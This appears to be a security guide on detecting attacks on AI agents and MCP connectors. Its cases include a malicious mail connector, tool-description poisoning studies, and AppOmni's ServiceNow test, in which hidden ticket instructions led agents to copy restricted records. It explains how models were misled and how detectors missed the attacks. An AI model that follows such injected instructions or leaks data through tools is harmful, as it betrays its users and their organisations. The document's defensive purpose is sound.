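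Koi, which sells software for screening packages and connectors, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email the connector sent. Koi's scanning software flagged the change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then found the line. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also records that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16 and sent email data out by blind copy.

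When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but connectors that companies had already installed kept copying their mail.

Koi's estimate of the scale is uncertain. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were active, which gave 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. However, The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation can account for many downloads.

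According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to September 17. If both dates are right, the package was harmless for two days, although Koi describes a tool that developers had come to trust over many versions. A policy of waiting a few weeks before installing a new package would have avoided this attack.

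Koi did not publish a customer's logs, but the code shows what they would have contained. The runtime log would have recorded the agent's request that the connector send a message to the intended recipient, followed by a success result. It would have omitted the extra recipient, because the connector added that address after receiving the request. According to Koi, nothing else in the package changed, so the tool's description would still have matched its approved fingerprint.

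The mail service's log would record the extra address. Koi tells customers to search their email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, and NopalCyber, another security vendor, recommends checking Postmark's records for unexpected destinations. The most useful rule compares the mail service's log with the agent's tool calls. If the service delivered a message to an address that does not appear in the agent's call, something between the agent and the service added it. This rule works without prior knowledge of the attacker's domain and would fire on the first stolen email.

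Watching the computer's network connections would have been much less useful, because the connector sent its mail through Postmark, as it was supposed to, and Postmark delivered the attacker's copy. NopalCyber suggests monitoring for lookups of the attacker's domain but notes that the data left mainly through mail. A company could still have used an endpoint tool to find which machines had the package, searching by name and version.

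Mail rules that flag a new outside address suddenly receiving a copy of everything already exist and are easy to write, so Koi's claim that no traditional security tool would flag the blind copy seems too strong. The inventory could have prevented the installation if somebody had compared the npm publisher's name with Postmark's.

### When the poisoned tool never runs

In the invoice scenario, the agent calls the malicious connector, so the connector's name appears in the log. An attacker can also use one connector's description to change how the agent uses another connector's tools. Suppose Dana's agent has a calendar connector whose description contains a false rule about where to send supplier mail. When Dana asks the agent to email Harlow Paper, it uses the genuine mail tool but enters the attacker's address. The log shows one call to the trusted mail connector and none to the calendar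 connector.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow such descriptions. They used 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. In each test, they added a poisoned tool description to the model's context, alongside a real server's tools, and gave the model a harmless request. They counted the attack as a success only if the model tried to carry out the malicious action with one of the genuine tools.

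Across 20 model settings, tool-poisoning attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never recognised the problem, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction or, less reassuringly, called the poisoned tool itself.

Attacks that only changed an argument, as in Dana's email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Those that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when some other request triggered them. A changed argument is also the hardest to notice, because the agent calls the tool the user expected, at the expected time, and only the recipient or file is wrong.

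Models with more reasoning were often easier to mislead. Qwen3-32b followed the malicious instructions in 58.5% of tests with its reasoning mode on and 23.7% with it off. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages cannot predict how a current agent will behave. With current agents too, though, an investigator who looks only at the connectors an agent called may never examine the one that caused the harm. The runtime should therefore record every tool definition in the model's context, or at least its fingerprint, whether or not the agent used the tool.

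### The extra call, and defences that missed it

Some attacks do involve a call to the malicious connector. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied tool descriptions that make an agent finish its task and then send a record of the conversation to an attacker's tool. The user usually receives a normal answer. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and server, the attack changed the share of tasks the agent completed by less than seven percentage points.

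The trace differs from a harmless one by an extra call between the last useful tool call and the answer. The researchers saw the same extra call in Cursor and Claude Desktop. Security teams can adapt the SIEM sequence rule from the previous section to look for a late call that sends one connector's text to another connector the task did not need. They can exempt normal transfers by listing which connectors may receive data from which others.

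Hu and colleagues also tested defences, using GPT-4o and GitHub's MCP server. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 62.64% of the time.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request to the model after outside text | 59.58% of attacks still succeeded |
| Review by GPT-4o | Asks a model whether each description is safe | Flagged 11% of poisoned descriptions; 55.38% of attacks still succeeded with the rest |
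| IPIGuard | Plans which tool calls depend on which others | 60.47% of attacks still succeeded |
| DataSentinel | Classifies text as safe or injected | Marked all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe |
| Instruction detector | Looks for signs of instructions in another model's internal activity | Flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions and 136 of 159 harmless ones |

The instruction detector flagged 91% of poisoned tool descriptions but also 85.5% of harmless ones, so a flag is very weak evidence of poisoning. If one description in a thousand is poisoned, a flag raises the chance only to about 1.06 in a thousand, because 0.910 ÷ 0.855 ≈ 1.06. Detection is difficult because harmless descriptions also tell the agent when and how to use a tool.

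These tests covered one model and one server, and better detectors may exist, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on scanning descriptions alone. Microsoft recommends its Prompt Shields product for inspecting tool descriptions and responses, but its scenario includes no detection or false positive rates. Fingerprints avoid the classification problem for changed descriptions, because the software only has to detect a difference and a person can judge the new text.

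Hu and colleagues recommend that the agent's own software, rather than a tool's description, control whether data may pass from one server to another. They did not test this approach. It should stop most leaks of this kind, but somebody would have to decide which transfers each task needs.

### Honest connectors that can read too much

An attacker can abuse a legitimate connector. The user may approve a tool meant for one project folder, while the program behind it can open any file the user can. If the program does not check the file path it receives, misleading text can get the agent to use the tool to read a stored password or private key. The tool then returns the file's contents as an ordinary result.

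In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and were able to install, start and classify 4,806 of them. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though their main purpose was unrelated to files.

The researchers describe the figure of 787 servers as a coarse screening signal. It does not show that those servers are vulnerable, since a note-taking connector, for example, has to save its notes somewhere. For stronger evidence, the researchers ran three tests on selected tools. They first planted a fake credential outside the folders a tool should need and checked whether a malicious request could retrieve it. Next, they confined the tool to its proper folders and confirmed that a normal request still worked. Finally, they repeated the malicious request under the same confinement and checked that it failed.

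This process confirmed 150 cases. The researchers reported 13 findings to the developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's connector for Git, the tool developers use to manage versions of their code. In one, the connector accepted a file from outside the project, and a later request to show changes returned the file's contents. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

The 150 cases do not show how common the flaw is across all connectors. The team could only test servers that started, and nearly all of those were written in Python or for Node.js, which runs JavaScript. A language model also helped decide which folders each tool should need, and the researchers did not measure how often it was right. They did show that the flaw occurs in many different connectors, including one from the company that created MCP.

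In most of the confirmed cases, the harmful file path was written plainly in the tool call's arguments, so a rule can flag any path that resolves to a location outside the project folder. An endpoint tool can monitor the connector's process and report when it opens a browser's password store or a folder of private keys. Confining the connector also produces a record of the files it tried to open but was blocked from reaching.

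### Tokens used for the wrong service

Remote connectors usually rely on OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server asks the user for consent and issues a token. The token has an audience, the service that should accept it. Problems arise when a different service accepts the token or when a connector forwards it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets three main rules. An agent's software must name the intended service when it requests a token. A connector must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the connector needs to call another service, it must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

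The last rule matters for monitoring as well as security. If a connector forwards Dana's token to a customer database, the database logs the request as coming from Dana's agent, with no sign of the connector. If the connector uses its own token, the database logs the connector's identity, and the trace ID links the request to Dana.

A SIEM can detect misuse by comparing each token's audience with the service that received it. It can also flag a token that appears at two services, if both log the token's identifier or a keyed hash of it. When a token doesn't contain a readable audience, the authorization server must supply it. Refused tokens should also trigger an alert. A wrong audience may just be a developer's configuration mistake, but somebody should find out why the token was sent to that service.

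None of this works if a connector accepts any token it gets, because its log will record a misused token as a normal success. A security team can test for this by sending the connector a token issued for a different test service and checking that the connector refuses it. The test is worthwhile because many implementations still omit the audience check, which confirms that a token was issued for the service receiving it, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

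The specification also warns of the confused deputy problem, in which a user's earlier consent for one program helps an attacker's program obtain access. This can happen when a connector uses a single registered identity to contact an outside service on behalf of many programs. The connector must therefore ask for the user's consent for each newly registered program, and a token without a matching consent record is a reason to investigate.

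The July release tightened some of these checks. Agents' software must now verify which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies the server, and must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the changes as refinements of established OAuth practice and notes that earlier versions already included the core requirements. A company that already monitors OAuth tokens can therefore extend its rules to connectors.

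But authorization is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules apply to remote connections. Under MCP's authorization specification, connectors that run on the user's computer should instead take their credentials from the local environment. The audience check would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which used a valid Postmark credential to contact Postmark.

### Whether the protocol is at fault

Local connectors are also the main subject of a dispute about MCP's design. To attach one, the agent's software runs a command from its settings. The command starts the connector, which communicates with the agent through a channel called stdio. An attacker who can change the settings can choose which command runs.

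OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical flaw in the protocol. OX, which sells software for finding security problems in code, says that MCP's official software kits pass the command on without restricting it, so every developer who builds on them inherits the risk. OX ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten vulnerabilities in products that use MCP. It also submitted a harmless test connector to 11 public registries, and nine accepted it.

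OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, in a supply chain with more than 150 million downloads. These figures measure how widely the software is used. An installation is open to this attack only if someone untrusted can influence its connector settings, and OX does not show how many installations meet that condition.

OX asked Anthropic to change the official kits to run only commands from an approved list or a fixed manifest. OX says Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking their inputs. Anthropic created MCP but donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

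The maintainers' written position is similar. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which is undated and does not mention OX, says that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". It adds that the stdio channel "is not a sandbox" and that companies wanting to limit a local server's privileges must do so themselves.

Other developers took the same view, according to replies collected in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. LangChain, which makes a popular kit for building agents, told OX that application authors must check untrusted input. Cursor said that users have to accept any change to the connector settings. The blog argues that each organisation is passing the problem to somebody else. It also reports that Anthropic later warned developers in its security documentation to use stdio connectors with caution.

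The maintainers are right that starting a local program means trusting it. An approved list of commands would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because its users intended to run it. Such lists are also hard to get right, and one of the ten vulnerabilities OX found lets an attacker bypass an approved list. Cantina, another security firm, notes that MCP's guidance already treats local setup as a risk that requires clear consent and a sandbox.

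OX has the better argument about defaults. Ten products contain versions of the same mistake, so telling each developer to be careful is evidently not enough. A stricter default in the official kits would protect developers who never considered that a web form or a misled agent could reach the connector settings. Developers who need more freedom could still turn it off.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes gaps that need attention before anyone can safely use MCP in security-critical environments. According to TechInformed, the agency attributes much of the risk to implementation, including weak access controls, poor approval processes and limited audit logging. The protocol's July release improved authorization for remote connectors, but its announcement mentions no new restriction on the commands that start local ones.

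A company can monitor this weakness while the dispute continues. The settings file that lists an agent's connectors should change rarely, so any edit is worth an alert that includes the old and new commands. The endpoint tool can also compare each program that the agent's software starts as a connector with the command in the inventory. This rule should cover only connector launches, because coding agents start many other programs. If the agent edited the file, the SOC should treat the alert as urgent, because users normally add connectors by hand or through the product's menu.

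## Detecting impersonation of agents and users

A log entry that names Dana shows only that somebody passed the mail server's check for Dana. It could have been Dana, her agent or an impostor. Attackers can exploit this in three ways. An outsider can pose as a user to an agent, which then works for the outsider with that user's rights. An outsider can also steal an agent's credential and use it without involving the agent. Or a hostile agent can present itself as a trusted one, or as the best one for a job, so that other agents send it their work. The next section covers the separate problem of genuine agents that pass on hostile messages.

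### When the log names only the person

Agents make it unclear who is acting even when there is no impostor. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, describes two common shortcuts. People give an agent their own password or token, or they run it on their own computer under their own account. In both cases the agent can impersonate the user, and the company loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action.

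If a user says she didn't send an email that went out under her name, she may be right, and either a misled agent or someone using stolen credentials may have sent it. The analyst can check the agent's runtime log, where a matching tool call suggests that the agent sent the email.

A company can reduce the ambiguity by registering each agent as a separate client with the identity provider. The token still belongs to Dana, but the sign-in record also names the program that requested it. This doesn't work if Dana gives the agent her password.

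NIST also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. A request for a delivery date is harmless, but a user who answers a request for a password gives the agent what it needs to sign in as them. MCP's documentation tells developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information, so a SOC can reasonably treat any request for such information as an incident.

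### BodySnatcher: an outsider posing as a user

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for support tickets and staff requests. Its chatbot accepts messages from outside platforms such as Slack, and its newer AI agents can receive work through the same interface. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security vendor AppOmni, found that an outsider could use this interface to act as any user. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

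The interface relied on two weak checks. It used a secret to identify the outside platform that sent a message, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. It identified the person by email address and linked the sender to whichever account had that address, without asking for a second factor. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore write to the chatbot as that administrator.

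According to AppOmni, this would have achieved little without the AI agents, because the chatbot's replies went to a preset address that the attacker did not control. But a message could also start an agent. The agent had to be active and the impersonated user had to have permission to run it, but the company did not need to have deployed it to any channel. ServiceNow supplied all its customers with an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello used it to create a new user and make that user an administrator, then reset the new account's password and signed in.

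The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer through the channel the impostor was already using. An approval step protects against impersonation only if the request reaches the real person through a different channel, such as a prompt on a registered phone.

The official vulnerability record, published by MITRE (2026) on January 12, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. AppOmni reported it on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30. The Hacker News reports that the update went to most of the systems ServiceNow hosts, and that customers who run the software themselves received patches to install. It found no evidence of real attacks, and an entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that entry two days after the record appeared, so a company that installed the patch late should still search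 its logs.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it also sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. It published no customer logs. Its demonstration does suggest what a defender could look for, in this order:

1. A message arrives through an outside integration that the company has never used.
2. The platform links the sender to an existing account, such as an administrator's, without a second factor.
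3. An agent starts that nobody has used for months, or that the company never deployed to that channel.
4. The agent creates a user and soon afterwards gives that user an administrator role.
5. Somebody resets the new user's password, and the account signs in for the first time.

Each event can have an innocent explanation, but the whole sequence should be rare enough to justify an immediate alert. A rule that waits for a new administrator would miss some attacks because, as AppOmni points out, an attacker could tell an agent to open another way into the system and would not need an account. An agent starting unexpectedly is an earlier and more general sign.

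A SOC can also compare the platform's log with the identity provider's and flag any administrator-level change made in the name of someone who has no open session. In BodySnatcher, for example, the impersonated administrator never had to sign in, because the flaw bypassed single sign-on. The SOC should limit this rule to serious changes, since employees who use the chatbot through Slack may have no ServiceNow session either.

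ServiceNow fixed the flaw by replacing the secrets and removing the example agent. Companies can still recreate the weakness in their own integrations, so AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, reviewing agents before they go live and retiring those that nobody uses. ServiceNow's management console lists agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. A SOC can also use that list for monitoring by setting an alert for when any agent on it runs.

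### Salesloft Drift: an outsider using an agent's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that Drift used for these connections. They could then present the tokens to Salesforce and read the records themselves, without having to mislead Drift's model.

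Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

The attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A password that a customer had pasted into a support case could give them access to another system. Affected companies had to watch for misuse of those credentials as well as Drift's.

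The report gives an unusually detailed set of traces:

| Trace | What Google found | Value for detecting other thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Counts of all accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then reads of user details and up to 10,000 cases | High, if the agent normally looks up one record at a time |
| Client name | Two names that Google marks as malicious, and two common Python libraries | Low, because the caller chooses the name and many honest scripts use those libraries |
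| Network address | Twenty addresses, 18 of them exits from the Tor anonymity network | High for Tor, lower for the two addresses at ordinary cloud companies |
| Deleted jobs | The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived | Moderate, since some software also deletes its finished jobs |

A company could have noticed several of these traces without knowing anything about the attackers. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers usually behaves much more predictably than an employee, who may work from a train one day and a hotel the next. A first request from Tor should stand out, as should a sales chatbot that starts counting every user in the database.

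Larsen and colleagues tell customers to check the activity of Drift's connection account, the Drift application's sign-ins and the Salesforce events that record each distinct query. A company can do this only if it was collecting those logs in August. The theft is a good argument for monitoring an agent's credential at the service that accepts it, because the agent's own log may not record what a thief does with the credential elsewhere.

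Google first believed that the thefts affected only the Salesforce connection. On August 28, it reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. An inventory of all of an agent's credentials makes it much quicker to find the others that may have been stolen.

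### False and poisoned agent cards

Agents that use A2A find one another through agent cards. A card is a file, written by an agent's publisher, that lists the agent's name, description, skills and network address and explains how to sign in to it. Before delegating a task, an agent can collect several cards, and its model may choose among them by reading the descriptions. The publisher of a hostile agent can therefore influence the choice through the description it writes.

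A false card can copy a trusted agent's name and description but give a different address, as in Sotiropoulos's cloned-descriptor case. A card can also give an agent's real name but exaggerate what the agent can do. Trustwave, a security company, demonstrated this in 2025 with a rogue agent whose exaggerated card led the delegating agent's model to choose it for users' tasks. The demonstration did not measure how often the method would succeed across models.

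A poisoned agent card contains instructions to the model that reads it, just as a poisoned tool description does. In the MCPTox tests described earlier, models often followed such instructions in tool descriptions. The tests did not cover agent cards, so their success rates may not apply to them, but the results suggest that a card could cause harm even if no agent ever delegates a task to its publisher.

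Suppose a false card for the payments agent appears in the directory that Dana's invoice agent uses. The invoice agent's log would show an ordinary delegation to "payments-agent", with only the address wrong. Comparing this log with the genuine payments agent's log would reveal that the genuine agent never received the request. A sudden drop in the genuine agent's work would be another clue.

The runtime should therefore record the card's fingerprint, the address it contacted and the other cards the model considered. Without a record of the other cards, an analyst cannot tell whether the model has started to send tasks to a new agent instead of an established one. For tasks that involve money or private data, a fixed list of approved agents is safer than letting the model choose from whatever cards it finds.

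A2A also lets publishers sign their cards with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has changed its text since.

A valid signature does not prove that the card's description is true, because a hostile publisher can sign an exaggerated or poisoned card with its own key. The reader also needs a trustworthy way to learn which company owns which key, since a key supplied alongside the card proves very little. An old signed card may still pass the check after the publisher has replaced it, unless the reader checks its age or version. The signature does not authenticate the server that answers, which needs its own check.

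Signatures are most useful against clones and altered cards, provided the company keeps a list of approved publishers and their keys. They are optional in A2A, so an unsigned card may come from a publisher that has not adopted them. A missing signature is a strong warning sign only when the same agent's card used to have one.

### Giving agents their own identities

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts in Entra ID, the directory that many companies use to sign in people and programs. A log can then name the agent instead of a person. The consultancy Compass Security (2026) spent about two weeks testing how well this setup resists attackers.

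Each agent identity belongs to a blueprint, a template for one or more agents. The blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions. To sign in, the blueprint presents its credential and obtains a temporary token for one agent. The agent identity then exchanges that token for one that a mail server or database will accept.

Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore act as every agent that belongs to it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that this holds even for agents in other companies' directories. Separate identities make it clearer which agent acted, but they also let an attacker impersonate many agents from a single blueprint.

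Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who could change blueprints and agents, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners could make every change the testers tried on it, and so could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. The owner may be an ordinary developer whose account is much less protected than an administrator's. In one demonstration, the testers started with an owner's account, took over an agent with powerful permissions and used it to give the owner's account the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory.

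Microsoft does not allow anyone to make an agent a Global Administrator, and it blocks certain permissions for agents. But when Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, Microsoft's system accepted 944 and blocked 97. The testers considered six of the accepted permissions dangerous enough to threaten the whole directory.

These results suggest raising an alert when a blueprint gains a new credential or owner, especially if its agents have powerful permissions, and when a new agent appears under a blueprint that another company controls. The outside company keeps the credential for such a blueprint, and the blueprint can always create more agents in the customer's directory. Those agents may inherit permissions that an administrator approved months earlier.

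Inherited permissions are also easy to miss during an investigation because they do not appear on the agent's own entry, so an analyst must also read the blueprint's settings. Compass Security's free tool, EntraFalcon, combines the two and runs 17 automatic checks on agent identities. The company's findings may soon be out of date because Microsoft is still changing the product. Its tests also left out Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules about when and from where an account may sign in, which might block some of these attacks.

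### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A separate identity for the agent solves only half of the attribution problem if the log then omits Dana. OAuth has an extension for exchanging tokens that allows one token to name both. The invented example below shows the main fields of a token that Dana's agent might use to read her mail:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
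  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1794474840,
  "exp": 1794475440
}
```

The first field names the person whose rights the agent is using, and `act` names the agent that is acting. The token is valid only for the mail server and only for reading. The last two numbers are its start and end times, ten minutes apart. If the invoice agent delegates to another agent, the new agent can be listed in `act` in a further token, with the invoice agent nested inside it, which preserves the order of the delegation chain.

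The service that receives the token has to record both names. If the mail server logs only `sub`, its entry will still show only "Dana". A team can check this by running a harmless test session and looking for the agent's name in the server's log.

Agents can sign in through Entra in three ways, and the choice affects what a log can show. An agent can act on its own, on behalf of a signed-in user, or through an "agent user", a secondary account that behaves much like an employee's. An inventory should mark agent users clearly, or analysts may mistake them for people.

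A token with two names does not show that Dana wanted a particular action. If a malicious PDF misleads the invoice agent, the agent will still present a valid token with both names in it. The token helps an analyst find the right session, but the analyst also needs the request and tool calls to explain what happened.

### Short-lived credentials

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. A thief has much less time to use a token that expires after ten minutes than one that lasts for months. Short-lived tokens also require the agent to request new ones regularly, so the identity provider has more chances to notice a request from an unfamiliar place.

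But the credentials used to obtain short-lived tokens need protection too. In the Compass Security demonstrations, the agents' access tokens lasted ten or twenty minutes, while the secret that the testers added to a blueprint through its owner's account was valid for a year. The Drift attackers stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, so shortening the life of access tokens would not have been enough to lock them out.

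NIST recommends tying tokens to the program that requested them. With one such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program signs each request with a private key. The service refuses a token that arrives without a matching signature, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. If the thief has taken over the machine that holds the key, DPoP may not help, so a SOC still has to watch how the agent behaves.

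### Where NIST's work stands

NIST has not yet produced a practical guide to agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercial products. They ask basic questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to a human's and how to keep a tamper-proof record of what the agent did.

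*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a talk on November 10, reports that the proposal drew more than 600 responses, but still describes the project as "planned". Meanwhile, NIST has started a series of blog posts, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

NIST's guidance on tokens is further along than the agent project. NIST (2026) released the final version on September 15. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A company that wants to prevent a theft like Drift's can use the guidance now.

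The agent project will help least with false agent cards. Booth and colleagues limit its first stage to agents inside a company, where the company can see and control more, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Companies that let their agents find unknown agents over A2A will have to write their own rules for some time.

### Signs of impersonation and their harmless explanations

| Sign | Possible attack | Harmless explanation | Check that helps to decide |
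|---|---|---|---|
| A known agent's credential appears with a new client or network | Somebody has stolen the token | The vendor updated its software or moved to other servers | See whether the queries changed too, and ask the vendor |
| An unused channel starts receiving messages | An outsider is posing as a user | A team is testing a new integration | Find out who switched it on, and whether the named user was active |
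| An agent's card changes | A false or poisoned card has replaced the approved one | The publisher added a skill or corrected the description | Compare the text, address and signing key with the approved card |
| An agent creates an administrator | An impostor is controlling the agent | The agent sets up accounts for new IT staff | Find the original request and confirm it with the person named |
| A blueprint gains a credential | Somebody is preparing to impersonate its agents | An engineer is replacing a credential that will soon expire | See who added it and whether the old one disappears on schedule |

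A new client causes more false alarms than the other signs, because ordinary software updates change client names. A SOC can record the change and raise an alert only when it coincides with a new network or an unusual query. The first use of a previously unused channel should produce far fewer alerts, because it can happen only once per channel.

In most companies, an agent creating an administrator account is enough to justify an immediate alert. If creating accounts is part of the agent's job, the rule can alert only when there is no matching request in the staff or ticketing system. The agent should not be able to write those requests, because an impostor could then have it file a matching one.

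An analyst who asks the named person to confirm an action should use a phone number or account that the suspected impostor doesn't control. For example, if Dana's agent can read her mailbox and reply in her name, the agent under investigation could answer an email asking whether she approved something.

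## Detecting privilege escalation from one agent to another

Dana's company allows its payments agent to pay any supplier, so a transfer looks the same in the agent's log whether Dana wanted it or text in a stranger's PDF prompted it. Only the delegation chain can show that the instruction came from someone who wasn't authorised to give it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows a similar payment through several systems. A user allows an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. The agent finds a message requesting a payment and hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment goes through because the payment service sees only a valid caller.

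The second agent is unlikely to object. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), common coding agents present a delegated task to the second agent as if a user had written it. Text that the first agent read in a document can therefore look like a user's request to the second agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may also accept one another's summaries without checking them, so a false claim of approval can pass from one agent to another too.

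### The ServiceNow test

AppOmni's BodySnatcher attack, described in the previous section, required impersonating another user. In a test published in November 2025, AppOmni showed that an attacker could also misuse ServiceNow's agents from an ordinary account, without impersonating anyone.

The agents belong to ServiceNow's Now Assist product. When one cannot finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator can search its team for a suitable agent, and another component passes the task to that agent. ServiceNow's default settings make this easy. Both language models available to customers supported the feature, agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. Unless configured otherwise, the agents work with the privileges of whoever started the conversation.

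AppOmni's Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads and categorises support tickets. The other can read, create and update records, including tickets. Costello then created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but could not read anybody else's. As that user, he opened a ticket and hid instructions to an agent in its description. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

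The table below reconstructs the session from AppOmni's account. Ticket A is the restricted ticket and ticket B is the attacker's.

| Line | Actor | Action | Authority used | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-privileged user | Opens ticket B | Own account | The user |
| 2 | Administrator | Asks the ticket agent to categorise ticket B | Administrator | The administrator |
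| 3 | Ticket agent | Reads ticket B | Administrator | The administrator |
| 4 | Ticket agent | Gets help from the record agent | Administrator | Text in ticket B |
| 5 | Record agent | Reads ticket A | Administrator | Text in ticket B |
| 6 | Record agent | Copies ticket A's contents into ticket B | Administrator | Text in ticket B |
| 7 | Low-privileged user | Reads ticket B | Own account | The user |

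Every line passes access control, because the administrator may read ticket A and edit ticket B, and the user may read a ticket they own. A rule comparing the two agents' credentials would also find nothing, because both agents used the administrator's. At line 4, the ticket agent gained indirect use of the record agent's tools, so it could change tickets as well as read them.

The attack is visible only in the last column, which an ordinary log doesn't have. An analyst has to infer that column's contents from the ticket's author and text, and from the fact that the ticket agent asked for help soon after reading it.

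Costello also got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. The impact depends on which tools the team's agents have.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Customers want agents to cooperate, and each default is reasonable on its own, but together the defaults can expose a company that never decided to let its ticket agent use its record agent. Costello, whose company sells monitoring for these agents, says that companies not closely examining these settings are "likely already at risk". That goes too far, because the attack also requires an agent that reads text from less privileged people and tools that run without approval.

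AppOmni recommends running any tool that changes records or sends email in supervised mode, so that the user reviews each action. Administrators should also leave the setting `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` at its default value of false. If it is true, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised.

Supervised mode would have given the administrator a good chance to stop the copying, since they had asked only for a category, but it depends on them reading the prompt. AppOmni's other main remedy, splitting agents into small teams that each handle one task, works even when nobody is paying attention, because the ticket agent could not have found the record agent.

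Smaller teams also leave fewer interactions to monitor. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible pairings of one agent that asks and another that acts. Twenty agents in a single team have 380 pairings, while the same twenty in five teams of four have 60.

### Comparing the authority used with the source's authority

Access control checks whether the permission a call needs, *p*, is among the calling account's permissions: *p* ∈ *A*(caller). To detect a confused deputy, a SIEM can run the same check on whoever supplied the instruction: *p* ∈ *A*(source). At line 5, the record agent needs permission to read ticket A. The administrator has it and the low-privileged user does not, so the rule raises an alert.

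Line 6 needs a different rule, because the user may well be allowed to edit their own ticket. The harm comes from exposing text to people who aren't allowed to read the original. If *R*(*d*) is the set of people who may read document *d*, copying from *d*₁ to *d*₂ is safe only if *R*(*d*₂) ⊆ *R*(*d*₁). The low-privileged user can read ticket B but not ticket A, so copying from A to B breaks the rule. The rule goes back to Denning's 1976 lattice model, which *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes as the classic basis for deciding which flows of information to permit.

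The rule about readers is better to build first, because it works without knowing whose instruction the agent followed. It needs the permissions on both documents and a way to detect text moving between them. Most of its false alarms will come from deliberate sharing, such as when an administrator pastes part of an internal ticket into a reply to a customer.

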